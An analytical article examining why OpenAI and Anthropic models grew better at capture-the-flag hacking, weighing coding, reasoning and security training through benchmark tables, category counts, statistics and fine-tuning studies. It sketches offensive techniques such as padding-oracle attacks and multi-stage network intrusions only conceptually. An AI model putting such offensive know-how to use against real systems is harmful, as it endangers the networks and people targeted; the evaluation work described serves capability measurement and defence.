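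After security training was added, the professional CTF score did not change on pass@12. The apparent gain was in the appendix score, and GPT-5.3-Codex also gained 13 points on Terminal-Bench and 26 on desktop computer use, but only 0.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. The CTF gain therefore came with a much larger improvement in operating a computer than in repairing software. This is consistent with a model that carries out its plans more reliably, but a single pair of models cannot show which change in training was responsible.

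The new successes on the cyber range suggest more than one cause. In the Binary Exploitation scenario, the model had to notice that an internal server was running a modified program, find a copy of it, work out how it functioned and exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI supplied the memory addresses needed for the attack. Training on vulnerabilities would help with this kind of work. The model also solved Medium Command and Control, the scenario with an unstable connection that Codex-Max had failed. OpenAI considered the idea behind the attack fairly simple but the execution difficult, with a lot of guessing, checking and waiting. Practice at long agentic tasks seems the more natural explanation for that success.

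The number of tokens a model could use also mattered. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release, the model made new findings on hard cybersecurity tasks after more than 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. METR had seen only modest gains from Codex-Max beyond 5 million tokens, although on a broader set of tasks.

### General models catch up

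GPT-5.4 Thinking, the next general reasoning model, roughly matched GPT-5.3-Codex. In OpenAI's tests, it scored below GPT-5.3-Codex but above GPT-5.2 Thinking on CVE-Bench, and it passed 11 of 15 cyber range scenarios, compared with 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In Irregular's tests, it scored 88% on network attacks, 73% on vulnerability research and 48% on evasion, all within five points of GPT-5.3-Codex.

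GPT-5.4 Thinking is newer than the coding model, so the two are not siblings, and its general improvements could have made up for less coding practice. It doesn't seem to have had much less practice, though, since it scored slightly above the models OpenAI compared it with on a test of reproducing code changes in a large internal project. By this point, "general" described what OpenAI sold the model for, so we can infer little from the label about how much code it worked on in training.

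GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, went further. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of 95 CTF tasks at four difficulty levels. The Decoder reports that AISI built the advanced tasks with the security firms Irregular and Crystal Peak Security, and that they cover reverse engineering, memory flaws, attacks on cryptography and disguised malware. GPT-5.5 narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the expert-level tasks. It also did about as well as Mythos on a 32-step simulated attack on a company, completing it in 2 of 10 runs against 3 of 10 for Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

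AISI regards such skills as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. As an outside tester, it has less reason than OpenAI to favour one account of the training. But its explanation includes both reasoning and coding, and its results for GPT-5.5 cannot separate their effects. The results do show that a model no longer needs to be a specialised coding version to reach the top of an independent CTF test.

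There appears to be no published comparison of either GPT-5.5 or OpenAI's later flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with a coding version of the same model. GPT-5.5's existing siblings differ from it in other ways. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model using extra computing power in parallel, so comparing the two would measure the effect of that extra computing power.

The other sibling, GPT-5.5 Instant, is from a line of models that answer quickly instead of reasoning at length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes it as the first Instant model the company treats as High in cybersecurity. This hints that a model can hack well without long reasoning, but OpenAI has applied the label before as a precaution, when it could not rule the ability out. The two models may also differ in more than how long they reason, so a cleaner test would compare a single model with and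 without long reasoning.

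## Did Claude models gain from coding, thinking or security training?

Researchers can compare a single Claude model with and without long reasoning. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, users have been able to turn on extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes a longer chain of thought. Anthropic, which develops Claude, also disclosed security training earlier than OpenAI did. It assigned researchers to improve the security skills of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Over four months later, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model directly trained to find vulnerabilities.

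### Claude's scores on Cybench

Anthropic tested successive models on Cybench, the public benchmark of 40 CTF tasks, but changed which tasks it used and how it reported success. The last three rows below come from *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity chapter in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, and from its companion page, *Cybench*. The other rows come from Anthropic's own system cards. "Not given" means Anthropic does not state the detail alongside the score.

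| Model and test date | Tasks run | Attempts per task | Solved at least once | Success per attempt | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 34 | Not given | 15 (44%) | Not given | Not given |
| Opus 4, May 2025 | 39 | 30 | 22 (56%) | Not given | Not given |
| Opus 4 retested, August 2025 | 35 | 30 | 16 (46%) | Not given | Not given |
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 35 | 30 | 18 (51%) | Not given | Not given |
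| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 37 | 30 | Over 80% | 60% | Not given |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 37 | Not given | Not given | 79% | Not given |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 (saturated) | 37 | 30 | 100% | 93% | Not given |
| Opus 4.5 retested, April 2026 | 35 | 30 | Not given | 89% | Off |
| Opus 4.6 retested, April 2026 | 35 | 30 | 100% | 100% | Off |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 35 | 10 | 100% | 100% | Off |

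Anthropic declared Cybench saturated after Opus 4.6 solved every task at least once and rarely failed an attempt. The benchmark therefore can't show whether later Claude models are better at CTFs.

The earlier scores mix improvements in the models with changes in the test. Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 tasks in May, but only 16 of 35 when Anthropic retested it in August. The smaller set leaves out at most five of the original tasks, so it still includes at least 17 that Opus 4 had solved. Opus 4 must have failed at least one of those in August, so the smaller set cannot explain the whole drop. Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4 by only two tasks, so that lead means little.

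Opus 4.5's success rate per attempt rose instead, from 79% on 37 tasks to 89% on 35. If the 35 tasks all came from the earlier 37, dropping two that the model never solved would have raised its score to only about 84%. The other five points presumably came from a better harness, different settings or repaired tasks.

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) has the fairest comparison over 2025. With ten attempts at each of 37 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.9% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.5%. One task was to extract malware from a recording of network traffic, then decompile and decrypt it. Claude took 38 minutes to do this, while Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need at least an hour.

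Sonnet 4.5's scores also show that converting pass@k into a success rate per attempt can be misleading. If all the tasks were equally hard, 76.5% with ten attempts would mean a success rate of about 13% per attempt, but Anthropic measured 60%. The model must have solved many tasks reliably and others almost never, so nine extra attempts added only about 17 points. If OpenAI's professional CTFs are similarly uneven, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded far more often per attempt than the 3% and 11% estimated earlier, and the gap between their per-attempt rates was much wider than eight points.

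### Thinking on and off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 says the company tested its best snapshots, versions of the model saved during training, with and without extended thinking. It reports the two modes separately for some safety tests, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. It breaks down the Cybench results by difficulty, category and number of attempts, but not by thinking mode. Even separate scores would show only how much thinking helps during an attempt, not how much the model gained from the training that made its thinking effective.

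Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first Claude model with extended thinking, so its lead over the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly indicates what the new reasoning training added. The lead was small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of 34 Cybench tasks, while the older model solved 14. On 36 other easy and medium challenges, Anthropic counted 17 successes for the new model and 13 for the old one. But Anthropic doesn't say whether extended thinking was on. The harness also used chain-of-thought reasoning and reflection, which may have given the older model some of the same benefit.

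Anthropic did vary how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet thought when answering four sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Thinking longer improved the score on only one set, which asked the model to find errors in laboratory procedures. More thinking therefore does not always help, though answering such questions has little in common with attacking a target over many steps.

The April 2026 tests come closest to showing what Claude can do without extended thinking. *Section 3* lists the mode as off, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task on every attempt. But the harness included a "think" tool that let the models reason between commands, so the result shows that they didn't need the built-in mode, but not that they could have solved the tasks without reasoning. It also can't show whether turning the mode off made a difference for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic's February test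 of that model included two more tasks and its score was reported without the thinking setting.

### The security work on Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic says Claude's skill at CTFs had been a by-product of developing generally useful assistants. For Sonnet 4.5, it also had a small team work on finding vulnerabilities in code, patching them, and testing simulated security infrastructure for weaknesses. Anthropic avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. Its announcement does not describe the training tasks or how large a part they played in the model's training.

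This work still overlaps with CTFs, even though it leaves out advanced exploitation. A solver usually has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and a model that practises patching flaws also learns to recognise them. The third skill, which the system card calls basic penetration testing, is close to what a CTF player does.

Anthropic called Claude 4's improvement "within expectation" for better coding and long-horizon reasoning, and described Opus 4.1's small gains as consistent with better reasoning and coding. It attributes Sonnet 4.5's results to better general coding and agentic reasoning, plus "targeted enhancements" in security skills. It had not measured the effects of coding and reasoning separately.

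Because Sonnet 4.5 also had security training, Claude's rise can't be attributed to coding training alone. Sonnet 4.5 scored roughly 20 points higher on Cybench than earlier models at various numbers of attempts. Coding practice might account for most of that gain, or it might have helped mainly because the model had become better at spotting flaws to attack. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Anthropic has released no version of Sonnet 4.5 without the security training. The same uncertainty may apply to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, since Anthropic could have reused the same training tasks.

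The timing suggests that the security work mattered. Before it, Claude's coding had improved much faster than its Cybench results. On 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 23% on average and Opus 4.1 fixed 44%. Over the same six months, the share of Cybench tasks solved at least once rose only from 44% to 51%, though Anthropic had changed the selection of tasks. The first model with the security work then showed what Anthropic calls an "almost step-like improvement". But that model was also better at reasoning and mathematics, so the security work was not the only change.

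Anthropic may already have better evidence. It tested several snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 during training and found that some did better on cyber tests while others did better in biology or autonomy. Publishing CTF scores from just before and just after the security training would come close to an ablation, though an imperfect one if the model was also learning other things in between.

The number of attempts and the spending limit also had a large effect. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from a short description. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of them with one attempt costing at most $2, and 66.7% when Anthropic allowed 30 attempts and removed the cost limit. The harness also seems to have mattered. The older Sonnet 4 scored higher in Anthropic's tests than in CyberGym's original tests, which limited it to 100 steps with short outputs. Anthropic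 let it refill its context window up to ten times, with automatic summaries of the earlier work, and thinks this may explain the higher score. If so, this is another case where a technique like OpenAI's compaction helped with security tasks.

### Sonnet 4.5 against Opus 4.1

Anthropic measures its security work by comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.1, released two months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often with one attempt per Cybench task than Opus 4.1, from Anthropic's more expensive line, did with ten. Sonnet 4.5 also did best on 23 private challenges that Anthropic developed with Irregular, the security firm that tested OpenAI's models. Most of its gains there came on medium and hard challenges, and it solved almost none at the expert level. Because the challenges were private, its lead is unlikely to come from memorised write-ups.

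Opus 4.1, though, was a small update to Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, while Sonnet 4.5 was a new model trained on web data up to July 2025. The two-month gap between their releases is therefore a poor guide to how much their training differed. Sonnet 4.5 might have beaten Opus 4.1 on Cybench even without any work on its security skills.

The cheaper Sonnet line had matched Opus before, when Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 each solved 22 of 39 Cybench tasks. Opus 4 did better on a broader set of 58 challenges, solving 31 to Sonnet 4's 25, so the larger model may have had some advantage that Sonnet 4.5 had to overcome. Comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4 would avoid differences between the two lines, but it would still not separate the effects of coding, reasoning and security training.

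### Claude in human competitions

Between February and June 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions designed mainly for humans. All seven took place before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, so they show how well Claude could hack before the announced security work. Two were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which teams protect a network from live attackers.

| Competition | Type | Claude's result |
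|---|---|---|
| CCDC Western qualifier, February | Network defence | 10th of 28 teams |
| PicoCTF, March | CTF aimed at high-school students | 297th of 10,460 teams, 32 of 41 challenges |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human, March | CTF open to people and AI agents | 30th of 161 teams, 19 of 20 challenges |
| CCDC Western regional, March | Network defence | 6th of 9 teams |
| PlaidCTF, April | Expert CTF | No challenges solved |
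| DEF CON CTF qualifier, April | Expert CTF | No challenges solved |
| Airbnb's competition, June | Invited teams from technology companies | 39th of about 180 teams, 15 of 30 challenges |

Claude's high placings, like GPT-5's, overstate how well it did. Anthropic puts Claude in the top 3% at PicoCTF, counting every registered team, but it was in the top 5% of the 6,533 teams that solved at least one challenge. Its two scores of zero look worse than they were, at least at PlaidCTF, where about 70% of teams solved nothing.

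Like GPT-5, Claude was fast at first and then got stuck. At Airbnb's competition, it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days. Claude started 32 minutes late at Hack The Box, but after correcting for the delay, Anthropic found that it kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. Running several copies on different challenges helped with speed. Extra time evidently did little to help with the remaining challenges, so Claude either lacked the necessary skills or couldn't make good use of a long attempt.

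Anthropic's account supports both possibilities. Anthropic says Claude lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges, and that only about 14% of human teams solved the one Hack The Box challenge Claude failed. Long events also exceeded Claude's context window, so Anthropic had it write a summary to a file when the window was nearly full, then continue from there. This generally worked, but in one CCDC round Claude eventually started philosophizing instead of defending the network.

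A bad summary can derail an agent. One CCDC server played an aquarium animation whenever anyone logged on. Each time Claude connected, fish drawn in text characters filled its context window and triggered an automatic summary. The fresh copy of Claude that received the summary had no record that it was trying to log on to a server. More hacking knowledge would not have prevented this failure, because the problem was memory.

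Claude's results also depended on its tools. At PicoCTF, it progressed most slowly when a researcher pasted challenges into the Claude.ai chat website and discussed them with it. It did far better with direct access to Kali Linux and its hacking tools. In the CCDC qualifier, Anthropic accidentally gave Claude an outdated tool for running commands, which hurt its performance. Agentic training could still have helped a lot, but some of Claude's later improvement could have come from better harnesses.

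Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), written with Irregular, says Opus 4 was already much better at changing its approach when an attack failed, instead of persisting with it. OpenAI had credited reasoning training with teaching o1 the same habit. Practice at debugging code could teach it too, so the improvement doesn't favour either reasoning or coding training as the explanation.

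### Why Mythos Preview became good at hacking

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model improved on earlier ones and could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to. Cybench could no longer measure such an improvement, but on CyberGym, Anthropic reported a single-attempt success rate of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6.

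Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities, which it called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all.

The difference matters because of Sonnet 4.5. A developer can train a model to find and patch flaws for defense and still truthfully say that it never explicitly trained the model to write sophisticated attacks. Anthropic's wording leaves open whether Mythos Preview had such training. If it did, the statement would mean only that the model's skill went further than Anthropic had intended. If it didn't, general training was enough to produce one of the best hacking models of its time.

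Even the stronger version would not show whether coding or reasoning was responsible, because Anthropic, like AISI, names both without estimating how much each contributed. Autonomy, the third item on Anthropic's list, could come from long coding sessions, other agentic work, or both.

Anthropic also has reasons to prefer this explanation. Saying that the dangerous skill emerged on its own lets the company avoid the accusation that it built a hacking tool. It also makes the model look more impressive, because becoming an expert hacker without being trained for it would suggest great general ability. And it supports Anthropic's warning that other developers' models will soon have the same skill, which makes its offer of early access to defenders look more urgent. That offer came with $100 million in usage credits, so the announcement promoted Anthropic's services as well as warning about the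 model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks without causing a catastrophe. This comparison bears on how exceptional Mythos Preview was, but it is not clear evidence that general training is enough. OpenAI had been training models to find vulnerabilities since GPT-5.3-Codex, so GPT-5.5 may have had security training.

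There are still reasons to take Anthropic's explanation seriously. It is a damaging admission, because it implies that Anthropic cannot keep hacking skill out of future models just by avoiding security tasks. Anthropic had also been open about training Sonnet 4.5 for security. But it could present that work as helping defenders, so it is harder to judge whether it would be as open about training that made a model more dangerous.

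Anthropic gave a similar but more cautious explanation for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5. It said the model was not optimised for cyber tasks and that any skill at them "likely emerges" from its general capabilities. That caution is reasonable because Anthropic reports no ablation. An outside auditor could at least check whether Mythos Preview had practised security tasks by reading the list of its training tasks, which would take far fewer resources than retraining the model without some of those tasks.

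## Do the categories that improved point to one cause?

Reasoning training and agentic coding training should help with somewhat different kinds of CTF challenge, so the categories that improved most may point to the cause. An overall score doesn't show which kinds of challenge a model has learned to solve.

### What each explanation predicts

In many cryptography challenges, the solver starts with all the material, usually the program that encrypted the flag and its output, and has to work out how to break the cipher. Reasoning training gives a model practice at problems like this, so if it drove the gains, cryptography scores should have improved most.

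Web challenges and binary exploitation depend more on feedback. A solver attacking a website sends a request, reads the response and adjusts the next request. To take over a running program, a solver might send it an input that is too long, look at where it crashed, change the input by a few bytes and run it again. Attacks on a whole network need even more feedback, since each captured machine may lead to others. Agentic coding training rewards a similar loop of running, reading and correcting, so if it drove the gains, these three categories should have improved most. Anthropic calls web exploitation more forgiving than other fields because a solver can test attacks locally and failure has milder consequences.

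A larger working budget or security training would produce much the same pattern of gains as coding training. A larger budget helps most where a solver has to run many commands. Security training like Sonnet 4.5's, which covered finding and patching flaws in code, should also help mainly with vulnerable software. A rise concentrated in web and binary exploitation would therefore fit any of these three causes. A rise in cryptography would be more informative, because the reasoning explanation predicts it most clearly.

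### Challenges that need both

Some cryptography challenges require many exchanges with a server. In a padding-oracle attack, the server reveals whether a message it decrypted ends in the correct format. The solver tries up to 256 values for each byte until the server accepts one, then uses that value to calculate the hidden byte. A 16-byte block can take up to 4,096 requests. A script sends them all, so a model may need only a few commands, but it has to write the script and get it working.

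Coding practice could therefore raise cryptography scores in a model that, like OpenAI's o1, often has good ideas but executes them poorly.

Gains in reverse engineering are even harder to attribute to one explanation, because both predict them. The solver has the complete program from the start, which suits a good reasoner. But the program is in a form meant for machines, and working out what it does can take a long session with a decompiler, which translates it into readable code, and a debugger, which pauses it so the solver can inspect its memory. Coding-agent training should help with such sessions.

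### Anthropic's results by category

Anthropic has reported results by category for several Claude models. Its system cards describe the same tools and 30 attempts per challenge each time, which makes the comparison fairer than most. These are the numbers of challenges that each model solved at least once:

| Category | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
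| Cryptography | 7 of 22 | 8 of 22 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Binary exploitation | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Network | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Total | 25 of 58 | 31 of 58 | 45 of 49 | 45 of 49 |

The later models' results are out of fewer challenges, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it was. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*, which describes the firm's joint evaluation of the two Claude 4 models with Anthropic, reports the same 31 and 25 solves, but out of 48 challenges. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic still describes sets of 15, 22, 9 and 8 challenges in the first four categories, but gives results for only 13, 18, 7 and 6. Those 44 challenges plus Opus 4's four network challenges make 48. So Anthropic probably ran the smaller sets on Opus 4 too, and its published totals included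 ten challenges that the model never attempted.

On that assumption, Opus 4.6 solved 14 more challenges than Opus 4. Eight of those were in cryptography, where the score doubled from 8 of 18 to 16 of 18. If the two models had been equally good at cryptography, luck would have produced a gap that large in Opus 4.6's favour less than 1% of the time. The web score rose by one challenge, and the binary exploitation score didn't change. This looks like the pattern we would expect if general reasoning training drove the gains.

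But cryptography also had by far the most room to improve. Opus 4 had failed ten cryptography challenges, compared with one web challenge and two in each of the other categories. Opus 4.6 solved a net eight of those ten, and it solved everything in web, reverse engineering and the slightly enlarged network set. The share of failures it eliminated in cryptography was therefore not exceptional. The coding explanation predicts a large gain in web challenges, but Opus 4 had failed only one, so a large gain was not possible.

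Binary exploitation is the exception, with two failures before and two after. That counts slightly against coding practice as the main cause, since this category should have benefited from it. The two failed challenges may be very difficult, though. Anthropic's category counts include the Cybench tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved every one of those at least once. All four challenges it failed must therefore come from the rest of the suite, which Anthropic designed to be substantially harder than public challenges.

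The category results are also weaker evidence about training because they include Cybench tasks, and a newer model's training data may contain more of the published solutions to those tasks.

The two Claude 4 models, which Anthropic released together and tested in the same way, show a different pattern. Opus 4, the larger, solved two more challenges than Sonnet 4 in binary exploitation and one more in each of the other categories. A larger model can evidently do slightly better in every category, which neither explanation specifically predicts.

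By 2026, the suite had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between good models. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 solved the same number of challenges in every category, although Opus 4.6 did slightly better on single attempts at Cybench. Because the models had 30 attempts per challenge, a gain in reliability might not change these counts.

### Where earlier Claude models improved

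The gains before Claude 4 were spread across categories. In an account of its security testing up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reports that successive generations improved at binary exploitation, web and cryptography, while reverse engineering remained a weakness. Anthropic also says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on Cybench without extended thinking, which was not clear from the model's system card, so that gain did not require long reasoning during the attempt. Anthropic calls the improvement over the previous two generations clear, but the lead over the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a single task.

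Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides better evidence about cryptography. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports gains in almost every category of the 23 private challenges it developed with Irregular, "most notably in the Crypto challenge". Sonnet 4.5 had also received security training, but Anthropic's description of that training doesn't suggest practice at breaking ciphers. Better reasoning is a more natural explanation, perhaps together with more reliable scripts. However, with 23 challenges split among several categories, each has only a handful, so one or two challenges could account for the whole gain in cryptography.

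Sonnet 4.5 also improved on long network attacks, where the coding explanation predicts a large gain. Anthropic tested it on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, using an ordinary command line instead of the specialised attack harness it had given Opus 4. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat earlier models on almost every measure. One network had 30 machines, including 15 web servers running software with a known flaw. Sonnet 4.5 was the first Claude model to reach any of the critical data there. No Claude model got anything from five other networks.

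Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that later progress was also greater on long attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on CTFs but "significant improvement" on multi-step attack simulations. This difference could mean that the model became better at carrying a plan through many steps, or that the CTFs had less room for improvement, as the web challenges in Anthropic's suite did.

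Anthropic's explanation adds little to the category results. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic repeats its explanation of Opus 4's gains almost word for word. It also repeats the claim that the new model was the first Claude to solve a network challenge without assistance, although Opus 4 had already solved two. Anthropic appears to have carried the explanation over from the earlier document, so the repetition should not count as a second finding.

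### How uncertain is a result based on seven challenges?

The binary exploitation category is too small to measure Opus 4.6's success rate precisely. The model solved five of seven challenges, or 71%, and one more or one fewer solve would change that score by 14 percentage points. If the seven were a random sample of similar challenges, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate would run from about 29% to 96%.

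Comparing the gains in two categories is even less precise, because the comparison combines four uncertain scores. On the smaller totals, reverse engineering rose from 4 of 6 to 6 of 6, a gain of 33 points, while binary exploitation stayed at 5 of 7. The approximate margin of error on the difference between those gains is

1.96 × √(sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four scores)

where p is the share solved and n is the number of challenges. For the two binary exploitation scores, p(1 − p)/n is about 0.029 each. It is 0.037 for the first reverse-engineering score and zero for the second. These add up to 0.095, which gives a margin of about 60 points. The reverse-engineering gain was therefore 33 points larger, give or take 60.

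This formula is crude for such small numbers, and it wrongly gives a perfect score zero uncertainty. But it also treats the challenges as separate samples, and the uncertainty would be smaller if both models faced nearly the same ones, as they probably did. Neither correction would make the difference reliable. The doubling in cryptography is the only category gain here that is clearly too large to be luck, but it doesn't show that cryptography improved more than other categories would have with as much room to improve.

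A category breakdown of OpenAI's scores could be more useful, especially for its clearest comparison between related models, in which GPT-5-Codex solved roughly eight more professional challenges than GPT-5. But OpenAI reports the professional score only as a single figure. If eight new solves fell at random among five equal categories, the chance of all eight being in web and binary exploitation would be (2/5)^8, or less than one in a thousand. Finding all eight there would strongly suggest that coding practice had helped with interaction in particular. A spread across the categories would suggest a more general improvement.

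### Do CTF scores follow coding or mathematics?

Another approach is to compare CTF scores with scores on other benchmarks. Coding training looks more important if models that are unusually good at coding for their general level are also unusually good at CTFs, while reasoning training looks more important if the models that are unusually good at mathematics do better.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The method then finds a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

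The first combination, which Epoch AI calls general capability, accounts for about half the variation and gives every major benchmark a positive weight. Coding and mathematics contribute almost equally, with a weight of 0.29 for Aider polyglot, a programming test, and 0.28 for a set of mock AIME problems. A CTF score that rises with general capability would therefore rise with both coding and mathematics scores.

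The second combination comes closer to separating the two explanations. It gives positive weights to tests of office work and computer use and to Factorio, a game about building factories. Visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, have negative weights. Models therefore score high on it if they are good at agentic work but relatively weak at mathematics. The five highest-scoring models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, were all from Anthropic, and GPT-5 was among the five lowest. Epoch AI named the combination "Claudiness" because of this pattern, though it was only borderline significant.

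Claude models should do better at CTFs than OpenAI models of similar general capability if agentic practice is the main source of CTF skill, and worse if mathematical reasoning is. Epoch AI's analysis doesn't settle this, because no CTF benchmark is among the most heavily weighted in either combination. In the closest comparison from a single outside test, the AI Security Institute found Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly level on its hardest CTFs. That gives no sign that either emphasis is decisive, but both models came out after Epoch AI's analysis and may no longer differ in the same way.

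The older models' results by category fit the two profiles somewhat better. Opus 4 solved all 11 of Anthropic's easy web challenges but only 4 of the 7 easy cryptography ones, though Anthropic may never have run some of the other three. Cryptography is the more mathematical category, and GPT-5, the model with the more mathematical profile, solved three cryptography challenges in live competitions, including two that Palisade Research rated as highly complex. This is only a hint that mathematical reasoning matters for cryptography, because the models took different tests and Palisade lists only successes.

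Epoch AI's method also can't show how much longer thinking helps, because it keeps only each model's best score across reasoning settings. It estimates missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the data, which could make benchmarks look more alike than they are.

### Why almost everything correlates

In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Rank correlation measures how closely two tests' rankings of the same models match, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. (Epoch AI's method note swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) A mathematics test therefore predicts a model's rank on a coding test almost as well as another coding test does.

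Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Models improve on most tests over time as developers use more computing power, more data and better methods. If five successive models each beat the last at CTFs, coding and mathematics, the rank correlation between any two of these sets of scores is exactly 1. A researcher could not tell from these correlations whether coding, mathematics or something else raised the CTF scores.

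Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon measurements, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 39 models from the same period on 14 benchmarks, treating the models like people taking a set of intelligence tests. He points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A general factor of this kind summarises how scores vary together but does not identify the training that raised them.

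Comparing only models released at about the same time would remove much of the shared trend but leave few models. Some pairs of benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison may share as few as five models. Two random rankings of five models would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time.

Even 20 models would not be enough to detect a modest difference. Suppose, for illustration, that their CTF scores correlated at 0.85 with coding scores and 0.80 with mathematics scores. The 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 0.65 to 0.94 for coding and 0.55 to 0.92 for mathematics, so the higher figure for coding could easily be due to chance. The real uncertainty would be greater, because models from the same developer share data and methods and so are not independent.

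### One ability or many?

Epoch AI offers two interpretations of the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark correlations.

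In the deep world, reasoning training and coding training both raise the same ability, so hacking skill would follow from either. Anthropic's view that Claude Sonnet 5's skill at cyber tasks likely emerges from its general capabilities is consistent with this. In the contingent world, higher CTF scores would require practice at similar tasks, such as debugging unfamiliar software or finding vulnerabilities. Coding training and security training would then be more likely than mathematics training to explain the gains.

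Epoch AI sees the Claudiness pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks as somewhat stronger evidence. That spending would make less sense if practice in one field readily improved performance in all the others, although developers might also buy specialised tasks to improve general ability.

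The category results fit something between these extremes. Claude improved at cryptography, where reasoning should matter most, and at long network attacks, where practice at running and correcting commands should matter most, so it is unlikely that one narrow skill produced all of its gains. Better reasoning most naturally explains the cryptography results, and more reliable agentic work most naturally explains the network results. But a single general improvement could have produced both, and we can't determine from the category counts or the correlations how much each kind of training contributed. This evidence also covers Claude much better than the OpenAI models behind the rise from 27% to 76%.

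## What do training experiments on open models show?

Outside researchers can train open models further, so they can run the kind of ablation that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published for CTFs. The results give little support to the simplest coding explanation, that any practice at software work makes a model better at hacking. In the most direct test, a small model fine-tuned to repair software did much worse at CTFs than a similar model without that training. Practice on CTFs helped more reliably, especially when it included failed commands and recovery from them.

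Three studies trained models for CTFs and measured the effect. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on simulated attempts at challenges. A companion study, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used attempts on real, running challenges instead. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on program-generated cryptography puzzles.

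| | Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Muzsai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Training data | 9,464 simulated attempts | 486 real attempts | Easy generated puzzles |
| Method | Imitation | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
| Harness | EnIGMA+ | EnIGMA+ | Python server |
| Test budget | 40 turns | 40 turns | 8 attempts, 8,192 tokens each |
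| Score before | 22.0% | 22.0% | 10% or 35% |
| Score after | 33.4% | 31.9% | 88% to 90% |

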